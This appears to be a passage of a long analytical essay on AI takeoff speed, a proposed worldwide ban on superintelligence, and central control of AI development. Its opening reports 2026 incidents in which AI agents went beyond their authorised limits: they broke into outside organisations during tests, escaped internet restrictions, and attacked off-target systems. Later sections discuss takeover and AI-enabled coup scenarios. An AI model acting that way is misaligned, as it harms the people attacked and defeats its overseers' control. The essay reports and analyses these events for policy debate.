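On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

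Both companies slowed down. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

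On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

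Gradualists can cite much about these events in support of their view. The agents caused real harm, but none of it was irreversible. People discovered what had happened, outside investigators examined it, and companies spent time and money dealing with it. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before releasing it to the public. METR's explanation of the Hugging Face attack also fits Barnett and colleagues' view that the most plausible future risks already appear in existing systems, such as AIs that exploit the way people score them.

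Yudkowsky's side can point to how poorly the safeguards worked. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. Another agent escaped its restrictions only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. The newer model was also not safer in every respect. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra without some of OpenAI's safeguards. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the test in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

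Kraus suggests that other capable agents might stop a superintelligence from taking over, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to cooperate against humans. More than half of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack. But they all came from one company and were working on the same kind of test, so their behavior is weak evidence about AIs from rival companies.

These failures are evidence about whether companies notice problems and fix them before they build something more capable, but not about what would happen with an AI that nobody could stop. The companies noticed the failures fairly quickly and took them seriously, but their first round of fixes was inadequate. That record doesn't support near-certain doom, nor does it justify much confidence in learning by trial and error.

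### Catastrophe without a critical try

Humanity could permanently lose control even if gradualists are right that no single AI will ever take over. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small steps, without any AI planning it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. Once AI can do these things better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

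A government might, for example, get most of its revenue from AI companies instead of from workers' wages. It would depend less on its citizens' cooperation, as some oil-rich states do now. If AIs also did the work of its police and army, protests and strikes would lose much of their force. The people who still had influence might use it to protect their position. Companies or countries that kept humans in charge might fall behind those that didn't, so each would have a reason to hand over more control to AIs.

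Each AI in this story might do exactly what its owner wants, yet hardly anyone would choose the overall result. There is no critical moment at which alignment has to work on the first try. The more that jobs, pensions and public services depend on AI, the harder it becomes to reverse course, and doing so could become impossible years before people realised they had lost control.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on people failing to respond for a long time. Voters would have years to tax AI companies, give everyone a share in them or reserve certain decisions for humans. Their AIs could also help them understand what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a way people could gradually lose control, but they haven't shown that it is likely.

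Raemon's LessWrong post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) gives a more pessimistic version. It starts from assumptions that he considers very optimistic: superintelligences turn out to be fairly nice, experiments on weaker AIs give useful information about stronger ones, and the world's defences stop any AI that tries to foom. However, nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority controls the world. He guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years.

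His reason is natural selection. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and if even one group of them wants to expand as fast as possible, its descendants inherit that drive and come to own more and more of the available resources. For a while, there is plenty for everyone, including humans living on a protected Earth. Eventually the unclaimed resources of the solar system run out, and minds that use their resources to look after slower, weaker beings lose out to minds that don't. Raemon points to empires that took land from weaker peoples as evidence that even beings with human values can treat the less powerful very badly.

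The timing depends on how large the expansionist group's advantage is. Suppose it starts with a millionth as many resources as everyone else combined. If that ratio grows by 50% a year, the group catches up in about 34 years; at 10% a year, it takes about 145. So Raemon's estimate of a few decades holds only if the group keeps a large advantage for a long time and others see what is happening but fail to stop it.

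Raemon accepts that superintelligent AIs might agree to prevent this. He thinks they would have to act early, because fast digital minds could experience hundreds or thousands of years in a single year, and later generations might no longer care about what earlier ones wanted to protect. The worry is reasonable, but he also assumes defences that can detect and stop an AI trying to foom, and similar defences might stop a group that expands too aggressively. He says he is very unsure about the whole argument. One reader doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead, and compared the attempt to someone in 1712 looking at an early steam engine and trying to make the industrial revolution go well.

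### What a fast takeoff adds

A fast takeoff would leave fewer chances to correct mistakes. About seven weeks passed between the start of the Hugging Face attack and the restart of OpenAI's largest training run. At that rate, a two-year takeoff would allow about 15 rounds of failure and response, and a three-month one would allow fewer than two. A week-long takeoff would be over before OpenAI had identified its own agents. AI might help people respond faster, but they would still need time to decide whether to trust its advice.

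More time does not guarantee safety, however. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control. Over 20 generations, the total risk is about 18%. If people learn enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total is only about 2%. A slow takeoff is therefore much safer if people learn from it, but otherwise it gives them more opportunities to fail. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly concludes that slow takeoff is probably better on the whole but not safer in every way.

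Without foom, Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore still have a serious argument that superintelligence is dangerous, but they couldn't be as confident that everyone will die. In a foom, developers have almost no chance to correct a misaligned AI, so premise 4 leads almost directly to disaster. In a slow takeoff, something else has to go wrong. Misaligned AIs might hide their aims through years of testing, or people might see the problems and carry on because stopping is expensive. The events of 2026 give more reason to worry about people carrying on, since the failures were visible and OpenAI was training its most capable models again within weeks.

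## Does a fast takeoff justify a worldwide ban?

For Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI, the policy in premise 6 is a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The prospect of a fast takeoff gives governments a reason to impose the ban early, because they could not react in time once the takeoff began. But the ban also has to work, and some of the beliefs that make a fast takeoff plausible would, if true, make a ban harder to enforce.

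### What the advocates propose

In March 2023, an open letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a TIME article, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he hadn't signed the letter because he considered its proposal too weak. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He thought that making superintelligence safe could reasonably take thirty years or more.

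In the most disputed passage of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of one. He did not propose using nuclear weapons or attacking any particular country.

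Later proposals added legal detail. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares added the limit of eight top AI chips that can be held without monitoring. Reason quotes the book's call for an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". The book's website also offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

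In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support going ahead. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, described how such a prohibition could work. They belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and their draft is the most detailed version of the ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a new technical body would carry out inspections. The draft sets these limits on training, counted in computing operations:

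| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are low. OpenAI used about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need, and because methods improve each year, so the same compute produces a more capable AI.

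States would also have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. They would register the chips' type, location and serial numbers and update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the threshold for the ban, so small unregistered clusters would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat.

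The draft also restricts research, including work on better training methods for general AI and on more efficient AI chips. Members would first respond to violators with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a state that is trying to build superintelligence, even if that state hasn't joined. A member can leave after a year's notice, but must first give up or disable its large clusters.

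The draft changed little in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same thresholds, and in July Scher and colleagues republished the draft in conference proceedings. They still say the political will for it does not exist. MIRI suggests that the United States and China approach it in stages, first promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then telling each other about major training runs, and only later negotiating limits.

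### What a fast takeoff leaves open

Even if a fast takeoff is likely and the resulting AI would be misaligned and impossible to correct, a worldwide ban is justified only if it meets three conditions that the speed of takeoff doesn't settle. Governments must be able to enforce it, they must be able to keep it going until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, and it must do better than less drastic measures.

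A fast takeoff is a strong reason not to wait. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop before anyone has trained a dangerous AI, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. A three-month takeoff would be over before the 120 days allowed for registering chips had passed. In a one-week takeoff, a government accused of cheating could wait five days before it had to answer. A ban would therefore have to be up and running well before takeoff began.

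But by the same reasoning, a ban that failed would do more harm. If one missed project could become unstoppable within weeks, inspectors would have to catch every such project while it still looked harmless.

### The enforcement dilemma

The proposed ban relies mainly on controlling chips, so it works best against an AI that needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes:

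| Size of cluster, in H100 chips | Can governments find it? |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, from its buildings and power use, and often from public reports |
| 10,000 | Probably |
| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 (the draft's limit) | Likely to be challenging |

The AI that Byrnes expects, trained on one gaming card, would not appear in this table. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concludes that it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they are running. His more cautious example, a researcher with ten H100s and a couple of weeks, would also be legal under the draft's chip limit. It would break the book's limit of eight, but using eight chips would take only three or four more days. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not withstand a new kind of AI that needed far less compute.

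If superintelligence needs vast amounts of compute, enforcing a chip ban looks much more realistic, because only a few organisations could try to build it and governments would know where their data centres were. But a project that size is unlikely to surprise the world as Byrnes's small group might. Its rivals would have large clusters too, and investors, suppliers and intelligence agencies would be watching. The need for compute that makes a chip ban more workable therefore also makes it less likely that an unnoticed project will leap ahead.

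Suppose a chip ban would stop 90% of attempts to build superintelligence that need a large cluster, but only 10% of those that need a handful of chips. Someone who sees an 80% chance that the first superintelligence will need only a handful should expect the ban to stop an attempt 26% of the time. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should expect it to stop an attempt 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a person can become more worried about foom and less hopeful about a chip ban at the same time.

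The dilemma applies more to some kinds of fast takeoff than to others. If AI took over a leading company's research and sped it up enormously, takeoff could be fast and still depend on hundreds of thousands of chips. The company could keep its progress secret even if everyone knew where its data centres were, but inspectors inside them might prevent the takeoff. The evidence from Anthropic concerns this kind of takeoff, so it supports a chip ban better than Byrnes's argument does.

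### Three ways round it

One reply is that the first superintelligence may need a large cluster even if later ones do not, which fits Greenblatt's objection to Byrnes. Controls on large clusters would then block the inefficient early versions. Researchers would have to make the method efficient before they saw it do anything impressive, which would probably take them much longer.

But governments would lose a possible early warning from a clumsy, expensive version of the new kind of AI. Without a ban, that version might appear first in a company's data centre, where safety researchers could study it. If a ban prevented that, the first working version might be an efficient one, running where nobody is looking. The ban would still delay the takeoff, but could make it more sudden.

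Governments could also restrict research, and Scher and colleagues think they would have to. They estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would fall below the monitoring threshold in just over four years. If the compute needed fell twentyfold each year, which is MIRI's higher estimate, it would take about 18 months. A single invention can also shorten that time considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress.

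A ban on chips alone would therefore not last long, so governments would also have to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. Around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people. Most researchers would also rather obey the law and keep a salary, so a ban on publishing and funding dangerous work would slow that work even if enforcement were imperfect.

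Research limits would do less against the project Byrnes fears. Scher and colleagues intend them to cover brain-inspired AI if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence, but they admit such work might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. Byrnes thinks progress now depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and put their papers and code online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate such research that he calls discussing it a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

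History offers some support for both sides. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. The United States also classed cryptography as a weapon until 1996, yet ordinary phones now use strong encryption. Governments can slow the spread of ideas for decades, but stopping it permanently is much harder when people want what the ideas make possible.

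The last reply is that a ban can be worth having even if it is temporary or imperfect. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks that people who worry about AI often treat obstacles that wouldn't stop it completely as if they had no effect. She points out that the world leaves many valuable technologies undeveloped, or develops them very slowly. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, for example, although no global police force stops them. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing huge numbers of people.

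Byrnes agrees that it would be better for AGI to come later, and says that slightly helpful policies are still helpful. Delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to make progress on alignment. But this argument applies to any measure that slows AI down, so it doesn't by itself justify a worldwide ban. A law that delayed superintelligence by two years with few downsides might be better than a global regime that delayed it by five and risked a war. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would provide about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably provide a couple of years.

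### Cheating and the use of force

Even if chip controls could work in principle, governments might not keep to them. The draft would let large data centres stay open to run existing AI, so a state that expelled the inspectors could quickly start banned training. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for smaller clusters, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in under three hours, or one about 850 times the limit in 100 days.

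Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead, so that anyone who cheated would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They also mention mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. That would make cheating harder, but each country would have to trust the other not to use the switch during an unrelated crisis.

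The draft's inspection rules have a more basic weakness. A short-notice inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence agencies and any whistleblowers, and earlier arms control treaties also relied heavily on national intelligence. But those treaties did not have to be perfect. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but by their own reasoning, a ban on superintelligence with the same record could end in extinction.

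That is why supporters of a ban want the option of force. People commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about how dangerous using force would be. One pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian nuclear facility in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that both were attacks by a nuclear power on a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody proposes bombing Russia. Members of an AI agreement would promise not to treat such strikes as acts of aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind a nuclear-armed state that had refused to join.

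Supporters answer that a clear threat makes an attack less likely to be necessary, because a state has little reason to build a data centre it knows will be bombed. They add that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. This is reasonable if the state believes the threat and there is good evidence against it, but neither condition is easy to meet. The draft treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, which may be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for action against forbidden weapons, but in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have.

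Leaders who believed in a very fast takeoff would be more likely to make mistakes like that. If they thought they had a week to act, they might bomb before checking the evidence, whereas if they expected to have two years, they could demand access, impose sanctions and wait.

### What people would give up

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms defends the ban against Collier's claim that it would "tank the global economy". He argues that most people would not notice a limit of eight H100s, since these chips cost about $30,000 each and very few people keep more than $200,000 of specialised hardware at home. People could keep using ChatGPT, and businesses could keep finding new uses for it, although the model would improve less often. Harms would also allow AI for medicine if it had oversight and did not become too general. He accepts that the world might miss out on large gains, but he says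 this is different from making people poorer than they are now.

Harms is right that stopping the growth of frontier AI is very different from shutting down the computers that run hospitals and banks. But losing the future benefits of AI would still harm people, especially those who are ill. Grace argues that restraint is possible, citing American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The disease was killing about 500,000 people a year, though nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved. The case shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that doing so might cause great harm.

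Reason makes a broader version of this objection. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology that already benefits health and productivity, and says that enforcing a complete research ban through militarised international bodies would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing". The draft is less sweeping than that, because it permits research on specific uses such as drug discovery, robotics and climate modelling. How much these exemptions would preserve AI's benefits depends on whether narrow systems can do the work. If a general model turned out to be far better than narrow ones at designing drugs, governments would have to either forgo some of those drugs or relax the ban.

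The promise that people could keep using existing AI has also become less secure since August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. People who kept access to such a model could use it to search for better algorithms, which the ban is supposed to prevent. Inspectors would then have to check how people were using AI as well as what they were training.

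Scher and colleagues do not know how hard that would be. They suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let the chips run existing models but make training new ones much harder. But a model can do forbidden research just by running, so slow cables would not prevent it. MIRI would close any facility whose chips inspectors could not verify. If nobody finds a reliable way to tell forbidden research from ordinary use, governments would have to either tolerate a serious gap in the ban or shut down much of the AI that the ban's defenders say people could keep.

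### Could the controls do permanent harm?

Monitoring AI chips would also intrude on people more than monitoring uranium does. Apart from weapons, uranium is useful mainly for generating electricity, and inspectors can monitor a power station without knowing how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips process private medical questions, company plans and political writing. The more closely inspectors have to examine how people use these chips, the more they could learn about those people.

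The research controls proposed by Scher and colleagues would also let governments interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might even consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. They would give whistleblowers legal protection and asylum, which would help expose governments that cheat but do less for a researcher whose harmless work an official had labelled dangerous.

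A government could use these powers against its opponents and keep them after the danger had passed. In the worst case, this could help create a permanent dictatorship. Scher and colleagues take this risk seriously, but they consider it smaller than the risk of carrying on without an agreement. In that case, they think, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, restrict exports and conduct extensive surveillance, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight could limit abuse.

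Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and would give its owners overwhelming power. If it is far away, or if several rivals would hold one another in check, the new powers would pose a risk for decades while preventing much less. The draft would also be hard to undo. It has no end date, and every member of the Executive Council must agree to any change, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after everyone else had decided they were a mistake. Any other country that wanted to leave would have to give up its large clusters. These rules protect the ban from short-term political pressure, but they would also make it harder to change for good reasons.

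### How a ban would end

Scher and colleagues say a ban might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and broadly agree on methods that work, and once governments can control misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Even then, they would want the first attempt to be a cautious project under international monitoring. These conditions are sensible, but researchers would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while the ban prevented them from building anything close to it. Experiments on weaker AI would help, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that such experiments would be enough.

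A ban could also end badly if the agreement collapsed. If chip factories kept running in the meantime, states would own more and better hardware than when the ban began, and they could attempt training runs hundreds of times the old limit within months. AI ability might then jump before people had much experience with the intermediate levels, which is the discontinuous takeoff the ban was meant to prevent. The draft allows the Executive Council to cap chip production, which would reduce the danger but also prevent some permitted uses.

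In an online discussion of *New Report*, MIRI's announcement of the draft, one participant answered the worry about a rush by arguing that a world able to decide how smooth its takeoff should be could pause for thirty years and still choose a slow takeoff afterwards. The participant also thought the draft had about as much of an exit plan as the alternative under discussion, because the draft creates an international body that can change the rules. This works if the body is still in charge when the ban ends. It doesn't help if a member ends the ban by walking out, and thirty years is a long time for the United States and China to keep any agreement.

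### Would something milder do?

Scher and colleagues reject several less extreme plans. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident it would be long enough. They doubt better defences would be enough, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may remain easier to carry out than to stop. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they doubt that companies can rely on AI to solve alignment.

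These are good reasons to think that each less drastic plan could fail. But the case for a ban also requires that a ban be less likely to fail, or at least that it reduce the danger enough to justify the much greater sacrifices it involves. Scher and colleagues are less confident about this, writing that it is hard to predict how well their own verification and enforcement measures would work. They could still be right that a ban offers the best chance. But someone who doubts a five-year pause because nobody can be sure it will succeed should apply the same standard to an agreement that rival powers would have to uphold for decades.

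A fast takeoff weakens any plan that waits for visible harm, but it is no reason to reject measures that governments can take in advance. Scher and colleagues list several that governments could start now, such as locating AI chips, setting up hotlines between the United States and China, and funding research into ways of checking how people use chips. Governments would need most of these before they could enforce a ban, and none requires anyone to bomb a data centre or stop training new models. Someone who expects foom therefore has a strong reason to want them immediately. To support the full ban as well, that person would have to believe that the dangerous AI will need a large cluster, or that governments can control research done without one.

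## Does a fast takeoff justify central control of AI?

Some people who accept the danger doubt that a worldwide ban would last and would rather put advanced AI development under a single authority. That would also be an extreme policy, because whoever received that authority might never give it up. The argument for central control depends heavily on premise 3. If the first project to build a superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, it matters enormously who runs that project and how careful they are.

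### Why one project seems safer

Competition leaves less time for safety. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its closest American rival and six months ahead of China, which is roughly the gap that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. The company can spend only a month making its AI safe before it loses its lead. If all the American companies merged, the joint project could spend six months. The extra five months would matter little in a takeoff lasting many years, but in one lasting a few months they could be most of the time available for safety work.

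Supporters also argue that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. One version compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are deadly. If each draw has a 10% chance of being deadly, one project carries a 10% risk and five carry a 41% risk. But this fits badly with the belief that the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone. If it does, the other four projects never draw, and the risk stays at 10%. Extra projects would then be dangerous only because they make everyone hurry, or because the least careful one is likely to finish first. The draws also may not be independent. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, all five projects will fail for the same reason, and merging them into one won't help much.

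### Three forms of central control

A single national project would bring a country's leading AI companies, or at least their chips and best researchers, under government control. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines this idea for the West. They think a merger could pool resources and give thieves fewer targets. It might also reduce racing among Western companies, but they can't tell how it would affect the race with China. A larger American lead might persuade China that racing was pointless, or frighten it into going faster.

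A merged project might not move quickly. It would have more chips than any one company, but also more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. Some people expect it to slow progress a great deal, which would suit people who want more time but not those who want to beat China.

An international project would share control among governments, as Good proposed. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines more recent designs, including one modeled on Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Intelsat's members paid for the system and got votes roughly in proportion to their use of it, so the United States began with a majority. Forethought describes this model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty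 in plain English. Its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but expects the details to be wrong.

Intelsat began in 1964, but its permanent agreements did not take effect until 1973. Governments that expected a takeoff to last only months would have to set up an AGI project well beforehand, or start with temporary rules and hope to improve them later.

Licensing is the mildest form of central control. Companies would still develop AI, but they would need a government's permission to train the most capable models. This would probably leave only a few large firms, because they could most easily meet the conditions. Those firms would still compete, so they would still be under pressure to hurry unless the licences also limited how fast they could develop AI.

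### Race, sabotage or stop?

People who expect a fast takeoff have used it to argue for contradictory policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence before China, and he expected the American government to take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted a comfortable lead so that the project could use part of it for safety work.

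In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to reach AGI first, calling for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (War on the Rocks, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause, responded that "An AGI race is a suicide race" (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026).

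Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also rejected the race, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage. Rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and end by attacking data centres. They expected this threat to discourage every state from seeking dominance, and called the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that the first superintelligence would be that powerful, but they want everyone to stop trying to build it.

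What separates these policies is what their supporters believe about alignment and about other governments:

| Policy | Further beliefs it needs |
|---|---|
| Race to be first | The leader can align its AI during its lead, and a rival's victory would be disastrous |
| Threaten sabotage | States can see one another's projects and damage them in time without starting a war |
| Build it jointly | Rival states would share control and keep to the rules, and the joint project could align its AI |
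| Stop | Nobody can align a superintelligence soon, and governments can enforce a ban |

The case for racing depends most on how likely a country is to align its AI. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and that the result is good for the country only if it wins with an aligned AI. If it has a 90% chance of aligning its AI, racing raises the chance of a good result from 45% to 72%. If it has only a 10% chance, racing raises the chance of a good result from 5% to 8%, and such a country should care far more about alignment than about winning. Racing can also make a good result less likely. If hurrying cuts the chance of alignment from 90% to 50%, the chance of a good result falls from 45% to 40%, even though the country is more likely to win.

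The Manhattan Project is a warning about racing. The United States began it largely because it feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. The Allies found good evidence of this only in late 1944, and by then the project had enough momentum to continue without a German rival. China's AI companies are much closer competitors than German physicists were, but a government could still misjudge how near those companies are to superintelligence and take unnecessary risks.

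Deterrence by sabotage works best against a project with a large, visible data centre and a takeoff slow enough for spies to notice. It would do little against Byrnes's small group, and in a one-week takeoff a rival might not have time to confirm what was happening before attacking. Sabotage also only delays a project. If states don't use the delay to work on alignment or reach an agreement, they will face the same decision again when chips are better.

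### Who would keep the controller in check?

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that even licensing would concentrate too much power. No one can guarantee that people won't use a general-purpose model to do harm, just as no one can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safety therefore have to keep the model itself inside a few companies and let everyone else use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People with full access can adapt the model and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to steal the model, train their own or get a senior job at an organisation that has one. Howard thinks the board issuing the licences could become the most powerful group in the world.

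Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. He favours making them liable for harm, requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and supporting open models that anyone can study. He reasoned that a model does no harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during both testing and training, which counts against his reasoning. Howard could call testing and training kinds of use, but rules on use would then have to cover what companies do inside their laboratories, as licensing is largely meant to do.

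Howard's case for openness also concerns the threat from human criminals. He expects well-meaning people to outnumber them and to use the same AI for defence. That is a reasonable hope for many kinds of misuse, but if the AI itself is misaligned, every copy will have the same fault. His warning about concentrated power does not depend on this hope, and it applies even more strongly to a single project than to a few licensed firms.

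Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how someone could abuse that power. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many may refuse. Advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways. Leaders could replace these people with AIs loyal only to the leaders. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later obey that person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought considers heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and says a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

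A single national project would put all three kinds of plotter close to the same AI. A fast takeoff makes this more dangerous, because courts and legislatures might have only weeks to notice an abuse and stop it. If the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, nobody outside it could remove its leaders by force. The prospect of that advantage is what makes a single careful project look so valuable, but it could also let a corrupt project rule permanently.

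A coup might help a misaligned AI. The plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and security, and they could not ask many humans to check it without revealing the plot. If the AI were misaligned, the plotters would have removed most of the people who could stop it.

Central control would add less safety in a slow takeoff, because competing projects would have years to find faults in weaker systems and learn from one another. A central controller would also have years to get rid of critics and make itself indispensable. If takeoff lasts a decade and no project gets far ahead, putting a single project in control would create a serious risk of tyranny to solve a problem that ordinary regulation might handle.

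### One project, one point of failure

Merging AI projects leaves fewer sites to guard but makes the remaining one a far more valuable target for thieves. Despite the Manhattan Project's extreme secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union enough information to build a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which it tested in 1949. An AI would be easier to steal than a bomb because a thief could copy the AI itself as well as the plans.

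Supporters of a single project reply that a government could protect one site better than it could protect six companies. In an online discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note, one participant accepted that a single project would probably be more secure, but expected that the American government could give very strong protection to two to five projects. The participant also doubted that a merged project would employ fewer people, which matters because each employee is someone a spy could recruit. If the participant is right, most of the gain in security comes from government protection, which the companies could have without merging.

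Mistakes would also be harder to catch in a single project. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and METR used other developers' models to check how much Anthropic had sped up. A single project would have no competitors to compare it with, and if it were military, outsiders might never learn that anything had gone wrong.

Someone could also take over the whole project at once, by winning an election, staging a coup or getting the right job. An American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and War on the Rocks argues that nuclear comparisons are useful mainly as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. The heads of AI companies already make decisions that could affect millions of people, and a national project might only transfer those decisions to a president.

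### Replies in favour of control

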